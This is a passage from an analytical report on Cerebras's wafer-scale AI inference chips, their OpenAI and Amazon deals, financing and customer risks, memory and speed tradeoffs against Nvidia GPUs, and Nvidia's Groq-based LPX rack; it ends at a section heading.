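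OpenAI's first product on Cerebras hardware looked like a specialist tool. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Debuts First Model Using Chips From Nvidia Rival Cerebras* (2026) reported on 12 February that GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark was a less powerful but faster version of OpenAI's latest coding model, for tasks such as editing specific pieces of code or running tests. OpenAI left the full model on GPUs. Xie and colleagues described Spark as less than a tenth the size of the full model and trained on its output. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software problems, the full model solved about 72% and Spark about 56%, according to Activant Capital's *Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026).

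This is stronger evidence than any analyst's opinion, because OpenAI had good reason to put its best coding model on its fastest chip if the cost was reasonable. Xie and colleagues thought cost was the obstacle. They said Spark's output was probably not worth $10 billion, and that how much OpenAI bought beyond the first 750 megawatts would depend on how good a model it could fit on Cerebras hardware. They also expected a model of Spark's size to match GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's leading model, within a year. If they were right, Cerebras could stay limited to smaller models and still run very capable ones.

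Text length matters as well as model size. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found that nearly half were too long for Cerebras's public service. Kansal (2026), writing for S&P Global in June, asked in *Cloud growth to power two-thirds of Cerebras revenue in 2026* whether the design would stay efficient as models grew.

In Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (11 May 2026), Ben Thompson made the most far-reaching case that the market for fast chips would be small. He distinguished "answer inference", in which a person waits for a reply, from "agentic inference", in which computers direct other computers to carry out tasks. He argued that speed is worth paying for only in answer inference, because nobody is waiting in front of an agent that runs overnight. Such an agent needs a lot of memory to track its work, but that memory can be slow and cheap. Thompson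 considered coding a temporary exception that would last while programmers still checked the results. He expected fast chips to find lasting uses in voice assistants and wearable devices, which he called "a meaningful market, albeit a relatively small one".

Thompson also thought Nvidia's expensive fast memory was unnecessary for most agents. But his argument rests on the doubtful assumption that when nobody watches an agent work, nobody cares when it finishes. A company waiting for an agent to repair a broken payment system does care, and if the repair takes 200 rounds, Lie's point about accumulating delays applies even if no programmer is watching. Thompson is probably right about routine overnight jobs, but neither he nor Cerebras has measured how much of agents' work is routine and how much is urgent.

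Several people who held the specialist view stood to gain from it. Mark Jackson of QumulusAI, which rents out GPUs, argued in MarketScale's *OpenAI–Cerebras Deal Signals Selective Inference Optimization, Not Replacement of GPUs* that Cerebras suited very large, narrowly defined services and that most organisations would do better with GPUs, which can also train and adjust models. The technical part of his argument is hard to dispute. AI Central's *Cerebras*, a newsletter article from February, also called GPUs indispensable for training and reported no sign that Nvidia was in trouble.

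In January Activant Capital, an investment firm, expected better software on Nvidia's hardware to win the inference market and Cerebras to stay in a niche. By 23 June it had partly changed its mind. It wrote that its two original objections, the cost of holding large models on the chip and the pull of Nvidia's software, still stood, but that it had underestimated the value of the niche. A laboratory can charge more for speed and use it to attract developers. It can also deny speed to competitors, and Activant thought OpenAI had done this by paying for Cerebras's output through 2028. That overstates how much OpenAI shut competitors out, since Cerebras kept other customers and was adding Amazon, but the value of speed does explain why OpenAI might pay a high price for a tenth of its computing.

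### The case that one dependence replaced another

A third argument, about customer concentration and geopolitics, became prominent in April, when Cerebras disclosed in its prospectus that two related institutions in Abu Dhabi had supplied 86% of its 2025 revenue: the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence with 62%, and G42 with 24%. Burke called Cerebras "functionally a captive hardware supplier" to one state's AI programme. TechInsights' *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026), dated 21 April, said both problems "remain unaddressed" despite the deals with OpenAI and Amazon.

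One of Burke's figures makes Cerebras's position look worse than it was. He reported that revenue from customers billed in the United States fell by 34%, from $282.7 million in 2024 to $187.6 million in 2025. But G42 supplied about $247 million of Cerebras's $290 million total revenue in 2024, so most of its purchases must have been billed in the United States. Sales to customers other than the two Abu Dhabi institutions were very small but growing fast, from at most $43 million in 2024 to about $71 million in 2025.

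Xie and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI is Cerebras's secured lender, its largest warrant holder and the source of "essentially all" of its backlog, a slightly stronger claim than the "significant amount" that Cerebras disclosed. They stressed that if Cerebras failed to deliver, all three relationships would suffer at once. Burke thought this a serious danger because Cerebras had mostly sold machines and had never run data centres on anything like the necessary scale.

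OpenAI could also lose interest for reasons unrelated to Cerebras's performance. AllMind AI's *Cerebras IPO* summarised an investor note that called the relationship both a moat and a "binary downside risk", the risk being that OpenAI might move inference in-house. OpenAI was already designing its own chip with Broadcom. The take-or-pay terms limit this risk for the first 750 megawatts but not for the optional 1.25 gigawatts, which matter most to anyone who hopes Cerebras will grow to AMD's size.

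Nolan and Goldman (2026) reported in *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’ as shares double* that Feldman responded to such worries on the day of the listing by saying that demand for AI chips was "not speculative". Nick Smith, an equity analyst quoted around the same time in Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy*, warned that the AI business "can turn on a dime". Feldman could point to signed contracts, but their value depends on whether the customer can pay, and most of the money was to come from one customer that was itself raising funds.

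#### Is the financing circular?

Some critics also questioned whether the deal was a normal sale. Doolpa's *Cerebras Files for Nasdaq IPO Under Ticker CBRS at $22–$25B Valuation* (2026) reported in April that developers on internet forums complained of "circular economics", because OpenAI was both a major customer and a prospective shareholder.

Financing is circular when a supplier gives money to a customer who then spends it on the supplier's products. The supplier's sales go up, but it has paid for some of them itself. Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips, drew this criticism. In the Cerebras deal, cash goes from the customer to the supplier, so Cerebras is not funding its own sales with its own cash.

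The warrant does act as a discount, however. Xie and colleagues value the full warrant, including the shares tied to the optional capacity, at about $2.74 billion, or roughly 10% of the revenue expected from OpenAI. They use $82.02 a share, the value in Cerebras's accounts at the end of 2025. For the firm order alone, the shares that depend on the loan and on Cerebras's market value are worth $823 million, or 4% of $20 billion. OpenAI also earns an undisclosed number of shares as the 750 megawatts arrive, so the discount on the firm order is between 4% and 14% at that share price.

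A discount of that size cannot explain why OpenAI ordered 750 megawatts, because no buyer commits $20 billion to capacity it does not want just to get a tenth of the money back in shares. But OpenAI and Amazon both negotiated warrants, which weakens Bryson's argument that their contracts are the best proof of what the technology is worth. Their orders are good evidence that large, expert customers want fast inference, but weaker evidence of what such customers would pay without a stake in the supplier.

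The wider circular financing around OpenAI deserves more attention than the warrant. OpenAI was spending far more than it earned, so its suppliers relied on its investors' money to get paid. SiliconANGLE reported in January that OpenAI was seeking at least $10 billion from Amazon, which has since become a Cerebras customer, and Nvidia was discussing a much larger sum. Cerebras's biggest contract may therefore depend partly on money from Nvidia, the company it hopes to displace.

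### Where the views conflict

Much of this disagreement is about emphasis. Burke expressed all three opinions in a single article. He thought Cerebras might grow to the size of AMD, and he called it a captive supplier. He also judged its preliminary agreement with Amazon strategically more important than the OpenAI order. That agreement gives Cerebras a specialist's role, handling only decode while Amazon's own Trainium chips handle prefill.

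Optimists and sceptics can use the same figure. Reuters' source expected 10% of OpenAI's inference to go to faster chips, and Moore estimated that fast inference might make up 10% of inference across the whole industry. The source's figure makes Cerebras sound minor, but Moore used his to recommend the shares. A company with a tenth of a very large market can be big and still depend on OpenAI for most of its sales.

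None of these commentators drew up a full list of predictions, but their arguments lead to different expectations.

| | Rival to Nvidia | Specialist beside Nvidia | Dependent on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Cerebras stays well ahead of Nvidia's new systems, and OpenAI moves its best models to it | The lead lasts for smaller models, and the largest stay mostly on GPUs | A lead in speed brings few other large buyers |
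| Customers | Several large companies sign up, some without receiving shares | Companies with coding or voice products add Cerebras to their GPUs | OpenAI replaces Abu Dhabi as the main source of revenue |
| Delivery | Capacity arrives on time and OpenAI takes up its option | The 750 megawatts arrive, and OpenAI uses little or none of the option | Delays quickly threaten both the contract and the loan |
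| Revenue | Well above what the OpenAI contract provides | Close to the contract, around $5 billion to $7 billion in 2028 | Rises and falls with OpenAI's payments |

Rapid growth up to 2028 would be weak evidence that Cerebras can challenge Nvidia, because the firm order alone would produce it as long as Cerebras delivers and OpenAI pays. Stronger evidence would be OpenAI running a full-sized leading model on Cerebras at a price customers accepted, or another large buyer placing an order without asking for a warrant.

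## Why Cerebras chips answer faster, and what the speed costs

On 13 August 2026 OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol, which it called its most intelligent model, on Cerebras chips to a small group of customers. Six months earlier it had offered only a much smaller model on them. Cerebras stores the whole model in memory on the processor itself, which makes the chips fast but also makes large models difficult to run on them. Nvidia stores the model in separate memory chips beside the processor.

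### Reading the model for every token

To generate each token, a chip has to work through all the layers of a model's weights, or parameters, in order. A GPU's processor can hold only a small fraction of the weights at a time, so it fetches them again for each token from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside it. The maximum speed for a single user, in tokens per second, is therefore the memory's bandwidth (the amount of data it can deliver per second) divided by the size of the weights each token needs.

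Many recent models, called "mixture of experts" models, divide their weights into groups and use only a few groups for each token. Only the active weights count towards the speed limit, but the chip still has to store every weight because the next token may need different groups.

Cerebras stores the weights in SRAM, which is memory on the processor itself. SRAM is much faster than HBM but takes up more silicon and costs more per bit. It fills about half the area of the WSE-3, Cerebras's current processor. The table's figures for silicon area and memory bandwidth come from Cerebras's May 2026 prospectus, and the others come from the analysis by Xie and colleagues at SemiAnalysis.

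| | Cerebras WSE-3 | Nvidia Blackwell package |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 46,225 mm² | About 1,600 mm² |
| Memory for the model | 44 GB of SRAM | 288 GB of HBM (Blackwell Ultra) |
| Memory bandwidth | 21,000 TB a second | 8 TB a second (B200) |
| Connection to other chips | 0.15 TB a second | 0.9 TB a second |
| Peak arithmetic | 15.6 petaflops, 16-bit | 13.5 petaflops, 4-bit (B300) |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops for the WSE-3, but that figure assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight calculations because they involve zeros. Without that assumption, Xie and colleagues got 15.6 petaflops.

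A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has 140 gigabytes of weights. If the model uses all of them for every token, a B200 needs 0.0175 seconds per token to read them, so it can generate at most about 57 tokens a second for one user.

The same model needs four Cerebras wafers, since three would hold only 132 gigabytes. Each wafer stores about a quarter of the layers, runs them and passes the intermediate results to the next. Reading all the weights once takes 6.7 microseconds in total, which would allow 150,000 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes about 9 microseconds.

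The actual speed is far from either figure. In October 2024 Cerebras reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had measured its service at 2,100 tokens a second on a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. That is 476 microseconds a token, so reading the weights took under 2% of the time. Sending results between the wafers probably took about another 20 microseconds. Most of the rest must have been delays within the wafers, where thousands of cores have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. The model has 80 layers, so each took about 6 microseconds on average.

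The Cerebras chip has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200, but it is not 2,625 times as fast because, with that much bandwidth, something else limits its speed.

### How GPUs get round the limit

GPU operators can raise the 57-token ceiling by storing the weights less precisely. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model shrinks to 35 gigabytes and the ceiling rises to about 229 tokens a second, possibly with some loss of quality. Operators can also split each layer across several GPUs, which read their shares at the same time. Eight B200s have a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes a second, which would raise the ceiling to about 457 tokens a second at 16 bits. A rack of 72 would raise it to more than 4,000.

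No operator gets near the last figure, because the GPUs have to exchange partial results in every layer. The delay in starting each exchange does not shrink with more GPUs, so each additional one adds less speed. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, August 2026) puts the practical speed of Blackwell GPUs at about 100 tokens a second per user with a reasonable number of users, and the theoretical maximum at 200. Those figures are for large current models, so they are not directly comparable with the Llama example.

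A GPU leaves most of its computing capacity idle when it serves one person. With 4-bit weights, a B300's memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second supplies enough data for about 32 trillion calculations a second, or a quarter of 1% of what the chip can do. The operator can use the idle capacity by processing other people's requests at the same time, which is called batching. In principle, each read of the weights could serve about 400 requests before computing speed became the limit. The memory needed for users' text usually runs out or slows the chip sooner, but batching is still the main reason tokens from GPUs are cheap.

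Cerebras can batch requests too, but its chips have less spare computing capacity per dollar. Xie and colleagues compared one wafer with 16 Nvidia GPUs, which cost about $1 million. Sixteen B300s peak at 216 petaflops at 4 bits, while the wafer peaks at 15.6 petaflops at 16 bits. The formats differ, so the true gap depends on how much precision a model needs. Xie and colleagues defended the comparison by arguing that most commercial inference is moving to 4 bits. For work limited by arithmetic, a buyer gets far more from the GPUs.

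### The limits of 44 gigabytes

A single Blackwell Ultra package holds 6.5 times as much data as a whole WSE-3. The wafer's capacity mattered little when large models had 70 billion parameters, but leading models are now much larger. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each fills 1,000 gigabytes, or 23 wafers, before Cerebras sets aside any memory for users. Burke also gave a figure of 23 wafers for a model with 2 trillion parameters, which would be enough if each parameter took 4 bits.

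Adding wafers makes room for a bigger model but, unlike adding GPUs, does not make any one answer faster. The connection between wafers is too slow for Cerebras to split each layer across them, so it gives each wafer a run of whole layers. A token still has to pass through all the layers in order, and each extra wafer adds a short delay.

The slow connection is hard to fix. TSMC prints the wafer by repeating one pattern 84 times, so any circuits Cerebras added for sending data off the wafer would appear in all 84 copies. In the middle of the wafer, those circuits would connect to nothing and take space from computing. Cerebras is working on an optical connection that would carry data off the face of the wafer instead of its edge. To build it, Cerebras would have to bond a second wafer, full of heat-sensitive optical parts, to one that runs very hot.

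#### Memory for users

Besides the weights, the chip has to store a record of each user's text, called the key-value cache, so that it does not reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users. On a CS-3, the system that houses the WSE-3, the cache and the weights share the same 44 gigabytes of memory.

Large models make this worse. One user's token can be on only one wafer at a time, so a single user would leave 22 of the 23 wafers idle. Cerebras needs at least 23 requests in progress to keep them all busy, and each request needs its own cache. The wafer works best with a small model and a few users, because a large model needs more users to cover the cost of the wafers and leaves less memory to serve them.

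Each CS-3 comes with a server that has 6 terabytes of ordinary memory, where Cerebras can store caches that are not in use. But the wafer's outside connection carries only 150 gigabytes a second. Loading 10 gigabytes onto one wafer would take about 67 milliseconds, enough time to generate 67 tokens at 1,000 tokens a second per user.

In their May article, Xie and colleagues found that the median coding-agent request was about 96,300 tokens long, while Cerebras had planned its service around an average of 64,000. The researchers thought the 64,000 figure reflected the service's limit of 128,000 tokens, which kept longer requests away.

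#### What it costs

Xie and colleagues estimated that the parts for one CS-3 and its memory server cost about $450,000, of which the wafer accounts for only about $20,000. Cerebras pays extra for printing masks that route the wiring around the defects in each batch, custom parts that deliver 25 kilowatts to a single wafer, and a cooling system that no other chip uses. The coolant has to arrive at about 21°C, so Cerebras's Oklahoma data centre needs a large chiller plant. Nvidia's racks can take water at up to 45°C, which lets its customers use outside air for cooling much of the time.

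At those figures, the 23 wafers for a trillion-parameter model would cost about $10 million in parts and draw 575 kilowatts. In August, Xie and colleagues made a fuller estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, set up to handle texts of up to a million tokens. It would need about 20 wafers at minimum, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Those 40 would require more than $20 million of equipment and a megawatt of power, or roughly $80,000 and 4 kilowatts for each request in progress.

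According to the May article, 24 CS-3s cost as much as five racks of Nvidia's GB300 systems. The racks would have about 100 terabytes of HBM in total, and the CS-3s about 1 terabyte of SRAM. The Nvidia racks would answer each user more slowly but could serve many more users, with much longer texts.

None of this gives a cost per token, which depends on how busy the machines are and how many tokens each user receives. OpenAI, which has run both kinds of chip, said in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) that GPUs deliver "the most cost effective tokens for broad usage". The post announced OpenAI's first product on Cerebras, so OpenAI had no obvious reason to overstate the value of Nvidia's hardware.

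Cerebras's choice of models for its public cloud also suggests that large models were expensive to run. In May 2026 the largest model in full production had 120 billion parameters, and the largest in preview had 355 billion. Cerebras had withdrawn Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters and had never offered DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2, two of the most popular large open models of 2025.

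But a model's developers can ease the problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro heavily compresses its key-value cache, and Xie and colleagues thought that with such methods and enough simultaneous users, Cerebras might become attractive even for models with over a trillion parameters. OpenAI can go further, because it designs its own models and agreed to develop some of them with Cerebras.

Better manufacturing is unlikely to add much memory to Cerebras's wafers. The first had 18 gigabytes of SRAM, the second 40 and the third only 44, despite a newer process. SRAM has nearly stopped shrinking, and TSMC's most common 3-nanometre process makes it no smaller than the 5-nanometre process Cerebras uses now. Fitting more memory on the same wafer would leave less room for computing. Cerebras has shown a concept for bonding a wafer of ordinary memory to the processor, but Xie and colleagues doubted its timing and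 feasibility.

The CS-4, which Cerebras unveiled in August 2026, does not change this limit. It uses a version of the WSE-3 that runs at twice the clock speed, which doubles memory bandwidth to 43 petabytes a second and the outside connection to 300 gigabytes a second. Memory stays at 44 gigabytes per wafer. A rack of three wafers draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, so each wafer uses nearly twice as much power as before. Parts may cost about the same per wafer as before because the machine is simpler to build. In mid-November the system was close to volume production, as the Chinese newspaper Securities Times reported in *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026).

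### Sharing the work with other chips

Cerebras's main way to reduce the cost is to use its wafers only for decode and leave prefill to a cheaper kind of chip, an arrangement known as disaggregated inference. Prefill takes about as much arithmetic per token as decode but reads the weights far less often, so it makes little use of the wafer's high bandwidth. A coding agent that reads 96,300 tokens and writes 1,000 could do most of its arithmetic in prefill, unless the operator has saved the results from an earlier request.

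In the design for AWS, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon's Trainium3 chips process the prompt, build the key-value cache and send it over a network to CS-3 systems, which generate the answer. Amazon plans to offer the combination through Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Burke thought the two companies might have to develop software together to keep both kinds of chip busy.

AMD (2026) announced a similar design on 23 July, in which racks of its Helios GPUs handle the prompt and Cerebras wafers generate the answer. AMD and Cerebras said the combination could produce up to five times as many tokens per second per watt as Cerebras wafers working alone at a similar speed per user. They estimated this figure for Kimi 2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, and had not measured it on working equipment. The comparison does not show that the combination is more efficient than GPUs alone.

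If adding AMD's machines raises output per watt fivefold, as claimed, then a data centre with only Cerebras wafers uses about five times as much electricity per token as one with both. OpenAI buys Cerebras capacity by the megawatt, so a gain on this scale could let it serve several times as many users with the same 750 megawatts.

In its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) said the AMD version would be in production in the fourth quarter of 2026 and that it expected to bring "the same 5x throughput benefits" to Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027. AMD's published modelling covered Helios, not Amazon's Trainium3, so the Bedrock figure needs separate evidence.

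Separating the two stages saves arithmetic but solves only part of the memory problem, because the wafers still have to hold each user's cache while generating the answer. Cerebras says it also supports dividing the work within decode. Every layer of a model has an attention step, which uses the cache of the user's text, and a feed-forward step, which applies most of the weights. An operator could keep the cache and the attention step on chips with plenty of HBM and run only the feed-forward step on the wafers. Nvidia intends to use Groq's chips in much the same way.

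This would free a lot of SRAM, but every token would have to cross between the machines twice in each layer. A crossing takes about 3 microseconds on the CS-4's network. In a model with 60 layers, the crossings alone would take 360 microseconds a token. That would limit each user to about 2,800 tokens a second, which is still much faster than most GPU services.

Operators also lose flexibility. In August, Xie and colleagues pointed out that a buyer of such a system fixes the balance between prefill and decode for five years or more when placing the order. The right balance has already shifted more than once. Reasoning models increased the amount of decode, and coding agents then reduced the computation needed for prefill because they reuse much of the same text. The owner of a GPU fleet can move chips from one stage to the other as demand changes.

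### What testers have measured

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on 12 February 2026, it reported a speed of more than 1,000 tokens a second. Xie and colleagues put the maximum at 2,000. A news article, *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, relayed a figure of roughly 15 times the speed of Spark's predecessor. But Spark is a much smaller model, so it would have been faster on any chip. The Decoder reported that Spark scored 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of programming work, against 77.3% for the full GPT-5.3-Codex.

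Some of Spark's responsiveness came from parts of OpenAI's own software that it rewrote at the same time, rather than from Cerebras's chips. OpenAI said it had cut the overhead of each exchange between a user's computer and its servers by 80%, and the wait for the first token by half. It planned to give all its models the same improvements.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test because OpenAI offers the same model at two speeds. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the model produces up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times as fast as OpenAI's standard service. The standard speed would then be about 54 tokens a second.

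This result suggests that Cerebras isn't limited to small models. In May, Xie and colleagues had expected a model of more than a trillion parameters to run on Cerebras at under 1,000 tokens a second, and only with serious compromises on cost. They were right about the speed and may also have been right about the cost, since OpenAI limited the preview to selected customers and said it would expand access as capacity grew. In August, they expected OpenAI to save memory by limiting GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras to texts of up to 256,000 tokens, a quarter of the model's usual maximum.

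Generating tokens faster does not speed up a whole task by the same factor, because the chip cannot speed up other steps, such as running a program or fetching a file. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), an article on Cerebras's website, reports that in a company test on 31 July, the Cerebras version finished GDP-Val, a set of tasks from professional work, 5.6 times faster than the standard version, with no loss of quality. If tokens came 14 times faster throughout the test, generating them had taken about 88% of the standard version's time. Even instant token generation would then have made the test less than nine times faster.

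Er also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. This comparison is less useful for judging chips because the two models differ and Cerebras ran each in its own developer's coding tool.

### Is it really 15 times faster?

Cerebras said in its prospectus that its service was "up to 15 times faster than leading GPU-based solutions" on leading open-source models. It made the claim in the founders' letter and the overview, but did not name the models or the GPU systems in either. Published results vary widely.

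| Model | Tokens a second on Cerebras | Compared with | Ratio | Source of speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, October 2024 | 2,100 | Fastest GPU service, about 130 | 16 | Artificial Analysis |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,522 | Nvidia Blackwell, 1,038 | 2.4 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Up to 750 | Same model, standard service, about 54 | Up to 14 | OpenAI |
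| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Up to 750 | Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode, about 150 | 5 | Cerebras, using Artificial Analysis for Claude |

The October 2024 test supports the claim, but the GPU services in it probably used Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, since Cerebras compared its memory bandwidth with Hopper's in the same announcement. The table's only comparison of Cerebras with a named Blackwell system on the same open model is for Maverick. Cerebras was 2.4 times as fast there, according to figures that TensorFeed attributed to Cerebras and Artificial Analysis.

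Much of the difference in speed comes from the GPU operator's choice of batch size. Standard services mostly use large batches to keep prices down, and Cerebras appears 14 to 16 times faster than those services. Its lead shrinks when the other supplier also aims for speed. The comparison with Claude's fast mode suggests the same, but it is weaker evidence because it involves a different model and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as GPUs.

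"Up to 15 times" therefore fairly describes what a customer might notice after moving from an ordinary GPU service to Cerebras, but it is a poor measure of the chips themselves. Cerebras has kept a clear lead in every published comparison, including those with faster GPU services, but a 2.4-fold lead would be much easier for Nvidia to close than a 15-fold one.

Cerebras has made larger claims elsewhere. By April 2026, Burke reported, Feldman was claiming decode up to 25 times faster than on competitors' GPUs, and Cerebras' product page *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* advertises the CS-4 as up to 30 times faster than GPU systems. Xie and colleagues expect nearly 4,000 tokens a second from the CS-4 on leading models and 2,000 from the CS-3. The CS-3 figure is hard to reconcile with the 750 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the CS-4 figure may be too high as well. Even if the CS-4 does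 double the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, users will see a smaller overall gain. In the GDP-Val test, doubling the model's speed would have raised the overall speedup from 5.6 times to about 6.8.

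## Whether Nvidia can match the speed

Nvidia has two ways to compete with Cerebras on speed. It has begun making a second kind of AI chip, based on technology from the start-up Groq, that keeps the model in SRAM as Cerebras does. Its customers can also get faster answers from ordinary GPUs by serving very few users at a time. In September 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis said that OpenAI was doing this for its newest fast mode. If that is right, Nvidia can also supply the kind of speed OpenAI sells.

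### From the Groq deal to a product

Groq had designed a chip for fast inference, which it called a language processing unit (LPU), and sold computing time on it. The $20 billion deal of 24 December 2025 gave Nvidia a licence to the design and most of the people who understood it. Groq remained a separate company with its own cloud service, and it now plans to install Nvidia's version of the LPU. Some of Groq's former engineers have since sued the board, alleging that the deal handed Nvidia both the chip and its team while the board withheld billions from other shareholders (Downing, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*, 8 October 2026).

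Nvidia unveiled that version, the Groq 3 LPU, on 16 March 2026, less than three months after its deal with Groq. That speed fits Jensen Huang's account that the two companies had been working together since the middle of 2025. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal produces its first chip* (2026), the LPX, the rack that holds the chips, is the first Nvidia has built around anything other than a GPU, and the company dropped one of its own planned chips after adopting it. Nvidia said it would ship the product in the third quarter.

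Nvidia's stated aim for the LPX was up to 1,500 tokens a second for AI agents communicating with each other, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from the launch. Nvidia did not present the LPX as a replacement for GPUs. Huang said he would give Groq chips a quarter of the space in a data centre used for coding and fill the rest with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU system, according to iTiger's *Nvidia Confirms Groq Racks Will Go Live This Year*. That is a larger share than the 10% of inference that OpenAI reportedly wanted to move to faster hardware, but Huang was talking only about coding, and he was selling both products.

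On 24 August, Nvidia (2026) announced that its LPX rack was in full production. It named Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, as the first cloud to adopt the rack, with Groq to follow. "Full production" refers to manufacturing, so customers may not yet be running the racks. Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA (NVDA)'s $20 Billion Groq Bet Goes Live This Year*, citing CNBC, said Nebius would deploy them later in 2026.

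Wccftech's *NVIDIA's 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* (2026) relayed Taiwanese reports that LPX racks were shipping ahead of schedule in the third quarter, though Nvidia had said in March that they would ship that quarter. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's November results filing, listed five clouds where Vera Rubin racks were shipping, including Nebius, but did not mention LPX deliveries. The LPX racks exist and some have probably left the factory, but there is no good evidence yet of a public service running on them, whereas Cerebras has sold fast inference to the public since 2024.

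### How Groq's design compares

Groq and Cerebras both started from the observation that a chip generating one token at a time spends most of its time fetching weights, so both put the weights in SRAM on the processor. Cerebras uses one enormous chip, while Groq connects many small ones very tightly. Each Groq 3 chip has half a gigabyte of SRAM, so a rack needs 256 of them to hold 128 gigabytes. A rack of Cerebras's new CS-4 holds almost the same amount.

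| | Nvidia Groq 3 LPX rack | Cerebras CS-4 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 chips | 3 wafers |
| SRAM | 128 GB | 132 GB |
| Total SRAM bandwidth | About 38,000 TB a second | About 129,000 TB a second |
| Connection from each processor to others | About 1.3 TB a second | 0.3 TB a second |
| Factory | Samsung | TSMC |

Cerebras has more than three times the memory bandwidth, but this advantage is limited because neither machine spends much of its time reading weights. The connections matter more. Cerebras keeps each layer of a model on a single wafer, while Nvidia splits each layer across many LPUs that work in parallel and then have to combine their results.

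Splitting a layer this way usually fails at high speed, because arranging each transfer takes longer than the time saved by sharing the arithmetic. In an ordinary system, one chip sends a request to transfer data, another confirms that it is ready, and the data may then have to wait for a free link. According to a technical article by Nvidia, Groq's system avoids this by scheduling every transfer before the model runs. Its compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions, accounts for every chip and link in the rack and sets the exact clock cycle when each piece of data will move. A chip can send 320 bytes as soon as it has computed them, and the receiving chip is scheduled to use them when they arrive.

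A schedule that the compiler fixes in advance suits work that is the same every time. Mixture-of-experts models may be harder to schedule because they choose different groups of weights for each token, so the full sequence of steps can't be determined in advance. Nvidia's main published test used a model that needs all its weights for every token, which avoided this problem.

Small chips are also easier to make. Nvidia can throw away a faulty LPU, and it does not need the machinery that Cerebras developed to power and cool a whole wafer. Samsung makes the LPUs, so they do not take up TSMC capacity that Nvidia needs for its GPUs.

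SRAM's small capacity still limits Nvidia. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each would fill eight LPX racks, or 2,048 chips, without leaving room for users' text. Cerebras would need 23 wafers, which would also take eight CS-4 racks.

Nvidia gets around this by pairing the LPX with Vera Rubin GPUs, which have far more memory. The GPUs can take over prefill or the attention step in each layer, as other chips can for Cerebras. Both arrangements still keep most of the large model's weights in SRAM.

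A third arrangement, called speculative decoding, does not. The LPX runs a small model that guesses the next several tokens. The large model, on the GPUs, checks the guesses in parallel, as in prefill, and keeps those before the first one it rejects. One read of the large model's weights may therefore produce several tokens instead of one. The gain depends on how often the small model guesses correctly, and code is often predictable. An operator could use this method to speed up a very large model by adding a modest number of LPUs.

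Cerebras can make similar arrangements, but it has to find partners. AMD says Cerebras plans to install AMD's Helios racks in its own data centres and sell the combined service first through its own cloud. Nvidia designs both halves itself and can sell them to a customer who already owns its GPUs.

### What testers measured on the LPX

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested an LPX system on Gemma 4 31B, Google's open model with 31 billion parameters. The system produced a median of 3,431 tokens a second with prompts of 100,000 tokens and 3,382 with prompts of 10,000, so the longer prompts did not slow it down. This is useful for coding agents, whose requests are often about 100,000 tokens long. Nvidia expects the speed to hold for texts several times longer, and reported a median of 4,767 tokens a second in its own test on coding questions.

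This model's weights would occupy 62 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The rack could read them in under two microseconds, but each token took about 291 microseconds. Reading weights therefore accounted for very little of the time, as with Cerebras's wafers.

Nvidia's 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma can't be compared directly with the 750 that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras, because Gemma is a small model and GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's best at the time. Cerebras reached 2,100 tokens a second in 2024 on a model more than twice Gemma's size, though with older software and probably shorter prompts. Nvidia ran the tested system in its own data centre, where it could choose how many other users shared it. Nvidia's article does not give a cost per token.

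Nvidia announced that the LPX was four times as fast as the "nearest alternative platform", which it did not name. That implies the other platform ran Gemma at about 850 tokens a second. If it was a Cerebras system, Cerebras has lost its lead on this model. But Cerebras may not have offered Gemma with such long prompts, in which case the comparison does not measure its chip's speed. For very large models, which matter most to OpenAI, Nvidia has published only a projection, based on a hypothetical version of the open model GPT-OSS enlarged to 2 trillion parameters.

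The LPX results show that Nvidia can pass 1,000 tokens a second with chips of ordinary size on at least one model of moderate size, so that speed doesn't require a wafer-sized chip. No one has publicly tested whether Nvidia can beat Cerebras on the same large model at the same price.

### Running GPUs with fewer users

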